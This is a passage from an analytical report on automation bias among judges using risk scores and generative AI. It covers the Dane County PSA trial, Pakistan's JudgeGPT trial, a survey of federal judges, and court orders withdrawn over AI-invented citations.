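These results suggest that a judge should record her own view before seeing a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this order on predictions about defendants awaiting trial. As Agudo and colleagues report, participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate first and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's.

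In Agudo's first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the system's advice were right, but only 32 were right after seeing its wrong advice. Making their own judgement first did not protect them when they had to confirm or modify the system's answer.

Agudo and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that the same thing happened in the second experiment. Participants gave their own judgement on the 100-point scale but chose "high", "medium" or "low" when the advice was on screen, so the two answers are not comparable. Of those who judged before seeing the advice, 31% were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong. If the cases were independent, about 68% were right in each, which is roughly what people in the first experiment achieved without advice.

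Agudo and colleagues propose that the person should decide first, the system should then give a second opinion, and someone else should examine any disagreement. This is practical for a bail score, since the judge could note her view in a few seconds before opening the report. It is less practical with an assistant that summarises the file, because she would have to read the file herself before seeing the summary.

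A summary also creates a risk that these experiments did not test. Agudo's participants saw every statement before the advice appeared, so they did not have to look for the contrary evidence. Their errors are closer to the strong form of automation bias, while a judge who reads only a summary mainly risks the weak form.

The weak form may respond better to design. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed research on people who work with AI systems. Like Haag, they conclude that explanations often do little to improve accuracy. They also conclude that explanations often do little to reduce automation bias. They see more promise in getting users to verify advice themselves, because people who put more effort into checking were less complacent about wrong recommendations.

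### What is known about judges

Almost everyone in these experiments was a lay person. Agudo and colleagues defend this choice by citing a 2021 study by Green and Chen, which they say found no difference between lay people and professionals. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that judges would bring different habits, experience and attitudes to the task, which could be confused with the effect of the advice. But randomly assigning judges to the conditions would solve most of that problem. Their argument explains why lay volunteers are convenient, but gives no reason to expect judges to behave like them.

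Psychologists have tested judges on other biases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments with hypothetical cases in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports existing beliefs) and hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as more predictable once it has happened). Others found framing effects (the wording of a choice changes the decision) and the base-rate fallacy (neglecting how common an outcome is in general).

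Legal training therefore does not remove ordinary biases, but only some of them would make judges follow a risk score. Anchoring would pull a judge towards the score. The base-rate fallacy would make her give it too little weight, since a risk score is essentially a base rate for similar defendants. Confirmation bias would lead her to accept scores that match what she already believes.

Judges also tend to use less information than they say they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. In older research by Ebbesen and Konecni, judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge with that habit might rely on a score instead, or ignore the score because she already has a recommendation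 to follow.

No experiment in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review gave sitting judges deliberately wrong AI advice, though one may exist, since their search was not exhaustive and mainly covered work published up to 2025. The laboratory studies of AI advice that they discuss, Green and Chen's and Grgić-Hlača's, used lay participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the evidence overall that judges rely too much on these tools, and they base this conclusion largely on how often judges override scores in real cases.

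There are good reasons to expect judges to resist wrong advice better than volunteers do. They have practice weighing conflicting evidence, they may have to give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. But a duty to give reasons helps most if the judge works them out before she sees the score. Otherwise she can find reasons in the file for the conclusion the score suggested. An appeal can correct a wrong decision to detain someone, but only after he has spent time in jail.

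Judges' working conditions are a reason to expect less resistance to automation bias. A heavy caseload divides attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency, and a tired judge has less energy to check the system's output. Fear of blame also makes a high risk score hard to reject, because the public is likely to hear about it if a released defendant commits a crime.

Grgić-Hlača's third study suggests that these pressures may matter more than a judge's wish to be right. Its participants responded to a reward for following the advice but not to one for accuracy. A court creates a mild version of the reward for following advice when it tells judges to keep exceptions rare, as the promoters of the Public Safety Assessment advise. An experiment with judges should therefore vary how much time they have and whether they must justify an override, as well as whether the score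 is right.

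## Court records and field trials of risk scores

Researchers can compare the decisions judges make with and without a risk score, or study cases in which judges override the score, but they cannot plant errors in real cases.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes what the researchers believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal cases. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered each new case in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even.

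The printout contained the scores, the facts behind them, and a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. A defendant who cannot pay the deposit stays in jail. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could therefore override the recommendation for good reasons that the PSA does not take into account.

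The published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count a decision as an error if the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new crime. They found that seeing the PSA did not significantly change how often the judge made either error. Because they used interim data, they present this as an illustration of their method and not as the trial's final result.

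### What the agreement rate reveals

Ben-Michael and colleagues published counts of the cases where the judge's decision matched the recommendation, including cases where the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
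| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge made the same choice as the PSA in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% of cases without it, so the printout accounts for an increase of only 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5% rate therefore does not measure how often the judge deferred to the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but according to these counts that is the rate for cases without the printout.

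If a judge in another court agreed with the tool in only 50% of cases without seeing it, but in the same 75.5% after seeing it, the tool would have changed at least a quarter of that judge's decisions.

However, the PSA had some influence on the judge in Dane County. Without the printout, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. If the printout never led the judge to reject a recommendation the judge would otherwise have followed, it reversed about 19% of those disagreements. The lay participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment switched in 23% of the cases where they had disagreed, so the judge may have been about as responsive as they were.

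This influence does not show in the overall bail rate, which hardly changed because an increase in one group of cases offset a decrease in another. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without the printout and 51.6% with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 14.9% of cases without the printout and 11.4% with it, though that difference could be chance.

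The printout may also have affected men and women differently. The share of women who had to post cash bail was 20.9% without the printout and 16.2% with it, while for men it was 26.4% without and 28.2% with. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* treats this pattern as only suggestive.

### The selective-labels problem

To count the judge's errors, researchers need to know how each defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, but they can observe this only for those who received one. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes ("labels") are observed.

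*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. A lender's records show which approved borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender therefore sees the errors that cost it money but not those that harm applicants, just as a bail court doesn't see which detentions were needless.

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. The table shows the missed-hearing figures from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which used a slightly earlier version of the data than Ben-Michael and colleagues did.

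| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later missed a hearing | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, missed no hearing | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row contains one kind of error, which the PSA raised by 0.2 percentage points. The last row includes the other kind, needless bail, but the share of that row it makes up is unknown. Because people were randomly assigned, the two groups should contain about the same share, *x*, of people who would have come to court on a signature bond. The rate of needless bail is then *x* minus 51.6% without the PSA and *x* minus 51.1% with it. Subtracting the first rate from the second cancels *x* and gives an increase of just over half a point. Total errors therefore rose by about 0.8 points.

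Chance could easily produce an increase that small, or a much larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in errors, calculated from the raw counts, runs from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 8.1. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for defendants' characteristics, which may narrow the interval, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Still, the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points, and even if all of that extra agreement had been mistaken, the resulting rise in errors would fall within the interval from the raw counts.

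Without a field trial, researchers can sometimes use the random assignment of court cases to judges. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. The lenient judge's ten extra releases account for six of the missed hearings, which suggests that about 60% of the similar people the strict judge detained would have missed court too. This reasoning fails if the judges disagree about who is risky, because the strict judge may then have released some people the lenient one would have detained. It also gives no information about people whom even the most lenient judge detains.

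In a 2018 study described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency in this way. They estimated that a machine-learning model could have reduced pretrial crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. The judges appeared to give too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people accused of minor offences and treated low-risk people facing serious charges as high-risk.

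### How the PSA would have done without the judge

In Dane County, by contrast, a court that followed every PSA recommendation would have done worse than the judge on some measures. No court tried this, so Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the result from cases in which the judge and the PSA disagreed.

In the group without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their behaviour after release was observed. In another 89 cases the judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown whether these people would have missed court on a signature bond. Each of these cases counts as an error by the PSA if the person would have missed court, and as an error by the judge if not. The gap between their error counts could therefore vary by 178 cases out of 943, or about 19 percentage points.

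Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by using outcomes from both halves of the trial. Despite the remaining uncertainty, they found that always following the PSA would have led to significantly more needless bail than the judge imposed. When the outcome was new violent crime, it would also have produced significantly more errors overall. The increase in needless bail was especially large for non-white defendants.

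This is evidence against Dane County's recommendations more than against the PSA's ability to predict. The county's rule for converting scores into recommendations called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A more lenient rule based on the same scores would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses.

Whether the judge or the PSA does better also depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, the results favour the judge if one needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed hearing. For violent crime, the ratio need only be at least 0.35. Below these thresholds, the results are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the results favoured following the PSA every time.

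Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the printout helped the judge choose the right recommendations to override. For new crimes, they found that showing it would help most in cases with fairly high scores on both main scales and a violence flag. Showing the printout only in those cases would have cut errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

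### One judge and half the cases

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part in the trial. The trial therefore shows how that judge responded but gives little indication of how much others might differ. Raji and Liu also argue that the design of such a trial can change how a judge responds to a tool.

The trial's analysis assumes that a printout in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. But judges try to treat cases consistently. A judge who sees the PSA in only half of them may ignore it throughout, or may learn which defendants tend to score high and apply that knowledge when there is no printout. Either way, decisions with and without the printout would become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect the tool could have.

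In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge starts following recommendations only once they come with more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a judge who receives the printout in half of cases never follows it, while one who receives it in every case always does. A trial that provided the printout in half of cases would therefore find no effect, even if the tool would change many decisions once the court adopted it fully. The Dane County judge did respond somewhat, so this all-or-nothing version does not fit, but a gradual version might.

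Raji and Liu model two other influences. A judge might respond less to a tool after too many high-risk warnings, and the number of warnings depends on where the designers set the threshold for "high risk". A judge might also respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes, which depends on how accurate a model the designers choose. The results of a trial of one version of a tool may therefore not apply well to another version.

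These are hypotheses based on research in psychology and related fields, and the trial did not test whether any applied to this judge. Researchers could test them with many judges by showing some the score in a quarter of their cases, others in half, and others in all. Economists already use such two-level designs, for example to study programmes for job seekers, but Raji and Liu note that few researchers have applied them to decisions made with algorithms.

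### Which recommendations judges override

Judges' overrides of risk scores follow patterns. In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing instrument that recommends alternatives to prison for some low-risk people. In an observational study summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from the recommendations. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while black defendants received longer sentences.

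Pruss adds that following Virginia's instrument strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from this effect, but black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the instrument's recommendations for alternatives to prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. They estimated reoffending by assuming that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same score. Because of the selective labels problem, this estimate would be too low if judges had used information outside the score to imprison the more dangerous people.

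In Kentucky, where Albright has studied bail decisions, a pretrial tool was meant to make bail less harsh. Pruss recounts that it did not increase releases overall and that it widened the racial gap in who was released. Judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants. This research also relies on observational data, so differences missing from the records could explain part of the gap. Still, an audit of the tool's scores alone would have missed a disparity that arose from judges' choices about when to follow them.

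Discretion can also reduce disparities. Pruss describes a study of a Pennsylvania algorithm for screening reports of child neglect, in which the staff who took the calls narrowed the gap between black and white children by considering each family's wider situation.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) investigated which judges improve outcomes when they override an algorithm's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges who received cases at random, and compared the results of their decisions with those of the recommendations. Judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

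The sample is small, and the study shows only which facts accompanied good and bad overrides, so courts should be careful about turning those facts into a checklist. But the results are a reason to doubt that courts should simply tell judges to make fewer exceptions, because that would discourage judges who notice an aggravating circumstance as well as those who overreact to an address.

### Judges who ignore the tool

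Judges sometimes depart from a report's recommendation without ever having opened the report, and court records may also fail to distinguish these decisions from considered overrides. The judges Pruss interviewed about Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument mostly ignored it. One did not know whether to expect its results in an email, a news blog or a "winter weather alert".

Pruss found that distrust was not the main cause of such behaviour, though a common explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice that people often attribute to distrust. Many judges did worry about racial bias or thought experienced judges would do better, but even some self-described "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed this instrument.

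The causes were largely organisational. The pandemic had disrupted the campaign to tell judges about the instrument, and judges did not always pay full attention to training. Pruss interviewed one judge while the judge was attending a virtual training session. The pre-sentence reports that the instrument encouraged judges to order also varied by county. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, they contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, they already included a different risk assessment.

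Pruss goes further and argues that the case supports abolishing tools that predict reoffending. Pennsylvania spent nearly a decade on an instrument that changed nothing, which gave the false impression that the state had acted against mass incarceration. That is a good argument against this instrument but a weaker one against such tools in general, because the judges objected to the information this one gave them and to how the courts had introduced it.

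### Whether the evidence rules out overreliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They base this on frequent overrides, the lack of a significant effect in Dane County, and the results from Virginia, where the instrument's influence fell over time. They also say researchers need to follow judges for longer.

The evidence counts strongly against the fear that judges simply follow risk scores. In Dane County, the judge gave a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases (48%) where the printout recommended cash bail. The decline in Virginia is also the opposite of what one would expect if judges became steadily more complacent.

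A small average effect is much weaker evidence that judges never follow bad advice. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and, without help, disagrees with a tool in 300 of them. The tool is right in half of those 300 cases. After seeing its recommendations, the judge switches to the tool's answer in 60 cases. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this could happen.

| How the judge responds | Switches when the tool is right | Switches when the tool is wrong | Right advice still rejected | Change in errors |
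|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises good advice | 60 | 0 | 90 | 60 fewer |
| Cannot tell good advice from bad | 30 | 30 | 120 | None |
| Follows only bad advice | 0 | 60 | 150 | 60 more |

Agreement rises by six percentage points in all three rows, close to the increase in Dane County. In the middle row, total errors do not change, but the judge makes 30 new mistakes by following the tool and rejects its correct advice 120 times. This overreliance and underreliance cannot be seen in the average.

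The changes in the other two rows would also be hard to detect. Dane County's raw counts give a margin of error of about seven points either way, and a trial with that margin would usually report no significant change even if errors had risen or fallen by six points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered", and it was large enough to show that the PSA did not transform the judge's decisions. But it was too small to show whether the decisions that did change were mostly right or wrong.

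Larger bodies of evidence are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts introduced risk tools. If 50% of defendants had been jailed before, about 39% would be jailed afterwards. That 11-point fall would be substantial if it were real, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the reductions as small. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

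The review also omits some relevant work, including Albright's research on Kentucky, Pruss's interviews, and *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), a study of Travis County, Texas, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers. It draws overwhelmingly on American research, so it is a weak guide to tools used elsewhere, such as Catalonia's RisCanvi.

A tool's lack of influence can help or harm defendants, depending on how accurate the tool is. In Dane County, following every recommendation would have led to more needless bail, so the judge's independence spared some defendants. If the tool were as accurate as the model Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, the same independence could keep people in jail whom the court could safely release.

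## Field evidence on generative AI used by judges

A bail judge's response to a risk score is easy to record because the court file contains both the printed recommendation, such as a signature bond, and the judge's order, such as cash bail. When a language model drafts the order, the file usually contains only the finished text, so nobody can tell from it which parts the judge thought through.

### How a draft differs from a score

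A judge who is given a score has to find her own reasons for accepting or rejecting it, whereas a draft order already includes the reasons. Judges sometimes discover that an argument doesn't work when they try to write it down, but a judge can sign a draft order without ever having tried to make its argument herself.

Errors can also be anywhere in a draft. Suppose a draft order contains 40 checkable statements, such as dates, names, quotations and the outcomes of earlier cases. If each has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the draft has no errors is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About a third of such drafts would contain at least one mistake, and the wrong sentences would read as smoothly as the right ones. The judge may also rightly agree with the draft's conclusion, which gives her little reason to look for mistakes.

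Finally, when a judge deletes or rewrites part of a draft, only the final version goes on file, so there is no visible record of the override. Even a court that kept every draft would learn little by comparing versions, because the judge may have checked and approved an unchanged sentence or never read it. In Dane County every decision was either a signature bond or cash bail, so researchers could compare decisions made with and without the printout. With drafted text they have to use less direct measures, such as how many cases judges resolve, how often the losers appeal, and how well the judgments are written.

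### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports all three measures from a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 district courts. These courts are badly overstretched. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month.

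The researchers built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. The chatbot is based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which newer models have since overtaken. When a judge asks a question, the software searches a collection of 129,235 court opinions and statutes and gives the model the ten passages that match best. Footnotes in the answer link to those passages, so the judge can check the answer against them.

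The trial had three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The first group is so large because many judges wanted the tool and the targeted course, and the Academy asked for more places. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its citations against the sources. The lecturer recommended summarising and improving existing text as valuable, low-risk uses. He warned against asking legal questions that are not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because language models often invent answers to them. The generic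 course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

Mehmood and colleagues say that targeted training increased use fourfold. Their main table shows a wider gap, with about 56 logins and 212 prompts per judge in the targeted group, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts in the group with generic training. Part of that gap may reflect time, since most judges in the targeted group received access months before the others. After 40 weeks with the tool, judges in the targeted group had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. Some of the targeted group's use was for five course assignments that required AI, but judges kept using the tool after the course ended.

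In a follow-up survey, 55% of the control judges who replied said they used generative AI frequently. Targeted training raised the share reporting frequent use by 13 percentage points, so comparisons between the groups show the effect of using AI more, rather than the effect of using it at all.

### How much faster the courts became

The trial's best-known result, a 6.3% increase in resolved cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups of judges. The latest court statistics ended in 2024, and the control group and the group with generic training did not start their courses until February 2025. For each district, Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of judges they had assigned to the first round of targeted training, in spring 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year than they had before.

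In the median district, the share was about 20%. The estimate for such a district is 1,848 additional cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200. Hours spent on research and administration did not measurably change, so longer working days are an unlikely cause.

The effect is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all the extra output, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases, or about 36 more a month for a judge who decides 115. Yet judges in the targeted group opened the tool once or twice a week and sent about five prompts. Trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, but something else may also have changed in those districts.

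Mehmood and colleagues randomly chose which volunteers trained first, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. Districts with many volunteers may have had more energetic judges or better managers. However, districts with high and low shares looked similar before the training, and their earlier trends differed little. The researchers also added the court statistics to their analysis after registering the trial, because the data had not been available when they registered it. With only one year of results after the training, the evidence that output rose is stronger than the evidence that it rose by 6.3%. The comparison also cannot separate the assistant's effect from that of the course.

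### What appeals and writing quality can show

To check whether faster decisions were more often wrong, Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals to other judges within the trial courts. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by less than 1%. The fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once, so the safest reading is that appeals did not noticeably increase.

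The appeal rate is weak evidence about errors. Suppose the assistant caused trained judges to decide an extra 10 cases in every 1,000 wrongly. In a district where a fifth of the judges had trained, this would add two wrong decisions per 1,000. If one in ten of the losers in those cases appealed, the appeal rate would rise from 19 to 19.2 per 1,000, a change about as large as the estimate's margin of error. A more persuasive judgment might also discourage the loser from appealing, whether or not it is correct. The rate at which higher courts reverse the decisions would be a better measure, but that data may take years to arrive.

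As a second check, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses and used a language model to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in 42% of comparisons for the control group and about 59% for the targeted group. Two Pakistani lawyers, who did not know which opinions were which, compared a sample of the same pairs. Their combined verdict matched the model's rating 70.6% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, so the model is a reasonable substitute for a lawyer on this task. However, the analysis covers only 259 judges, and a more cautious statistical test does not rule out chance. The researchers found no measurable change in length or readability, and no increase in biased language about women or religion.

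Even a clear improvement in writing would not resolve the main worry about drafts, which is that they may misrepresent the evidence. The evaluators judged how clearly an opinion presented the facts and the law. A clear, well-argued opinion can still omit a hospital letter or misreport what a witness said, and a reader who has only the opinion cannot tell.

### What judges asked the assistant to do

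The chat logs are the most direct evidence of how judges relied on the assistant. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to do work closer to judging, such as assessing what the right decision was, producing the reasoning, or writing an order with little input.

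Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not seem to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most prompts, but if the overall share also holds for judges in the targeted group, each of them sent roughly 40 prompts of the last kind, where overreliance would do the most damage. The logs cannot show whether overreliance happened, because they record what a judge asked for but not what she did with the answer. One judge may paste the assistant's reasoning into an order, while another may ask for it only after reaching her own view, to check what she has missed.

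Targeted training led judges to ask the assistant for more summaries and text improvements and fewer answers to open legal questions, and to tell it more often to carry out a decision they had already made. This probably reduced the number of invented precedents. Whether it made judges' reliance on the assistant safer overall is less certain, because omissions from a summary are much harder to find than an invented precedent, which a judge can expose by looking it up.

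The researchers did not give any judge in the trial deliberately wrong advice, so the trial cannot show how often judges follow bad advice. They could easily have tested this in the course homework. Researchers could give judges with and without targeted training the same draft, with one invented precedent added and one important fact from the file left out, and count how many judges catch each fault. They would need to repeat the test with newer models, which should make fewer mistakes but may also lead judges to check less.

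### How many American federal judges use these tools

JudgeGPT came with a course and an official sponsor, but American federal judges have mostly found their own AI tools. In December 2025, Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association invited 502 randomly chosen federal judges to take a survey, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly.

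The low response rate, 22.3%, matters more than the researchers' margin of error of about nine points, which covers only random sampling error. About 69 respondents used AI, so the true share among all 502 judges could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 who didn't reply used it, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers acknowledge that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

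The wording of the question also affected the results. When asked about particular tasks, 50.9% of respondents said they did not use AI, but only 38.4% said they never used any of the listed tools. Some judges who count as users may have done little more than try a tool.

Legal research was the most common task, at 30%. Only 1.8% of judges, or about two people, reported using AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions". Both figures may be too low, because judges have reason not to admit to either use, and the survey took place weeks after two of their colleagues publicly explained how AI had introduced errors into their orders.

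Judges may also not know how their staff use AI. Several respondents were unsure, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. Respondents reported that staff used AI for legal research about ten percentage points more often than judges did. One described a law clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. They did no harm because the clerk had already done the research.

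### Three documented failures

Letters from two judges and a published appeal court opinion document three cases in which such errors reached an official order. In the summer of 2025, federal district judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. In March 2026, California's Court of Appeal decided *Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over a dog in which a family court had relied on two precedents that do not exist.

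| | Neals | Wingate | *Campos v. Munoz* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | ChatGPT, used by a law school intern | Perplexity, used by a law clerk | A Reddit article and, apparently, an AI tool |
| Who failed to check | The judge's chambers | The judge's chambers | Lawyers on both sides and the court commissioner |
| Who found the error | Lawyers for the defendants | Lawyers for the defendants | The losing party's side, on appeal |
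| Time until someone reported it | 22 days | Three days at most | About a year |

### The orders by Neals and Wingate

Neals's order concerned an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge, listing the mistakes that the company's lawyers had reported. The opinion quoted two statements that the defendants were not alleged to have made. It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and misreported courts as having refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

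Neals (2025) wrote to the office that administers the federal courts that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the rules of both the law school and Neals's chambers. The chambers rule was unwritten. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check, but someone entered this one on the court's public record before any of this review. Neals does not identify that person in the letter. He removed the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote to him and issued a new one in August. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote in the new opinion that does.

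Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the state's lawyers objected that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, made factual claims the record did not support, and referred to four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Wingate (2025) explained, much as Neals had, that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the court's record of the case, and that an early draft had gone out without review.

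If these accounts are right, both chambers failed mainly through ordinary carelessness. The drafts went out without review, so no reviewer gave the AI's output too much weight. A tired human clerk's unchecked draft could have gone out the same way, though it would have been less likely to contain invented quotations.

The intern and the clerk are harder to judge. Both could have checked the output against the evidence. The names of the parties, for example, are in the record that Wingate's clerk was trying to summarise. Accepting the output without consulting that evidence would be the weak form of automation bias. But both knew that a draft normally went through several more checks, and they may have intended to verify it later or assumed that someone else would, though it is unclear from the letters which.

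The judges' own part is also unclear. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both signed the final rulings. If that includes the withdrawn versions, each judge either signed an opinion he had not read closely or read it and missed the errors. Missing the errors would not necessarily be automation bias, because neither judge said in his letter that he knew of the AI use beforehand, and a judge who thinks his clerk wrote a draft is trusting the clerk rather than the AI. Both judges were also answering a senator's questions about their own conduct, which gave them a reason to prefer an explanation based on a misplaced draft.

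The mix-up may have happened partly because a language model can produce a complete, polished text at the first attempt, which makes an early draft easier to mistake for a final one. A person's early draft often has gaps, notes and missing citations that mark it as unfinished. This is only a hypothesis, since neither judge describes what the draft looked like.

Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and requires staff to print all the cited cases and attach them. Printing the cases would expose an invented precedent, but only someone who compared the order with the record would notice that it named four people who had no connection with the case. Neals has put his ban on AI drafting and research in writing. This removes any doubt about the rule, but the ban still depends on staff obeying it, which the intern did not do.

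### Invented precedents in Campos v. Munoz

The California opinion, which appears in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, involves many more people who did not check a citation. After Joan Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership, Torres Campos asked a court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article in which a blogger described "Marriage of Twigg" as a landmark California ruling on custody. No such case exists, and the citation belongs to an unrelated criminal case.

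Munoz cited Twigg in her statement to the court. Her lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, a cousin working for free, cited it in a letter to the other side. Bonar also cited a second case, "Marriage of Teegarden", with a false date and reference. A real case of that name concerns financial support for a sick husband. Torres's lawyer did not question either citation. After the hearing, the court commissioner ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order, a common practice in busy courts. She included both false citations in the order against her own client, and the commissioner approved it.

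Torres's side first pointed out the invented cases about a year later, when it tried for the second time to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed for a missed deadline. Bonar called the accusation baseless and accused her opponent of failing to do basic research. She also supplied a decision date and two further references for Twigg, all of them false. She admitted that the decision did not exist only after the court ordered her to produce it. She later conceded that she might have taken some of the false information from AI tools.

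The Court of Appeal held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses her discretion, but it let the order stand because Torres's lawyer had drafted it and had not objected at the time. It fined Bonar $5,000. A week later it added a footnote urging judges who do not use AI themselves to verify the citations in orders that lawyers draft for them.

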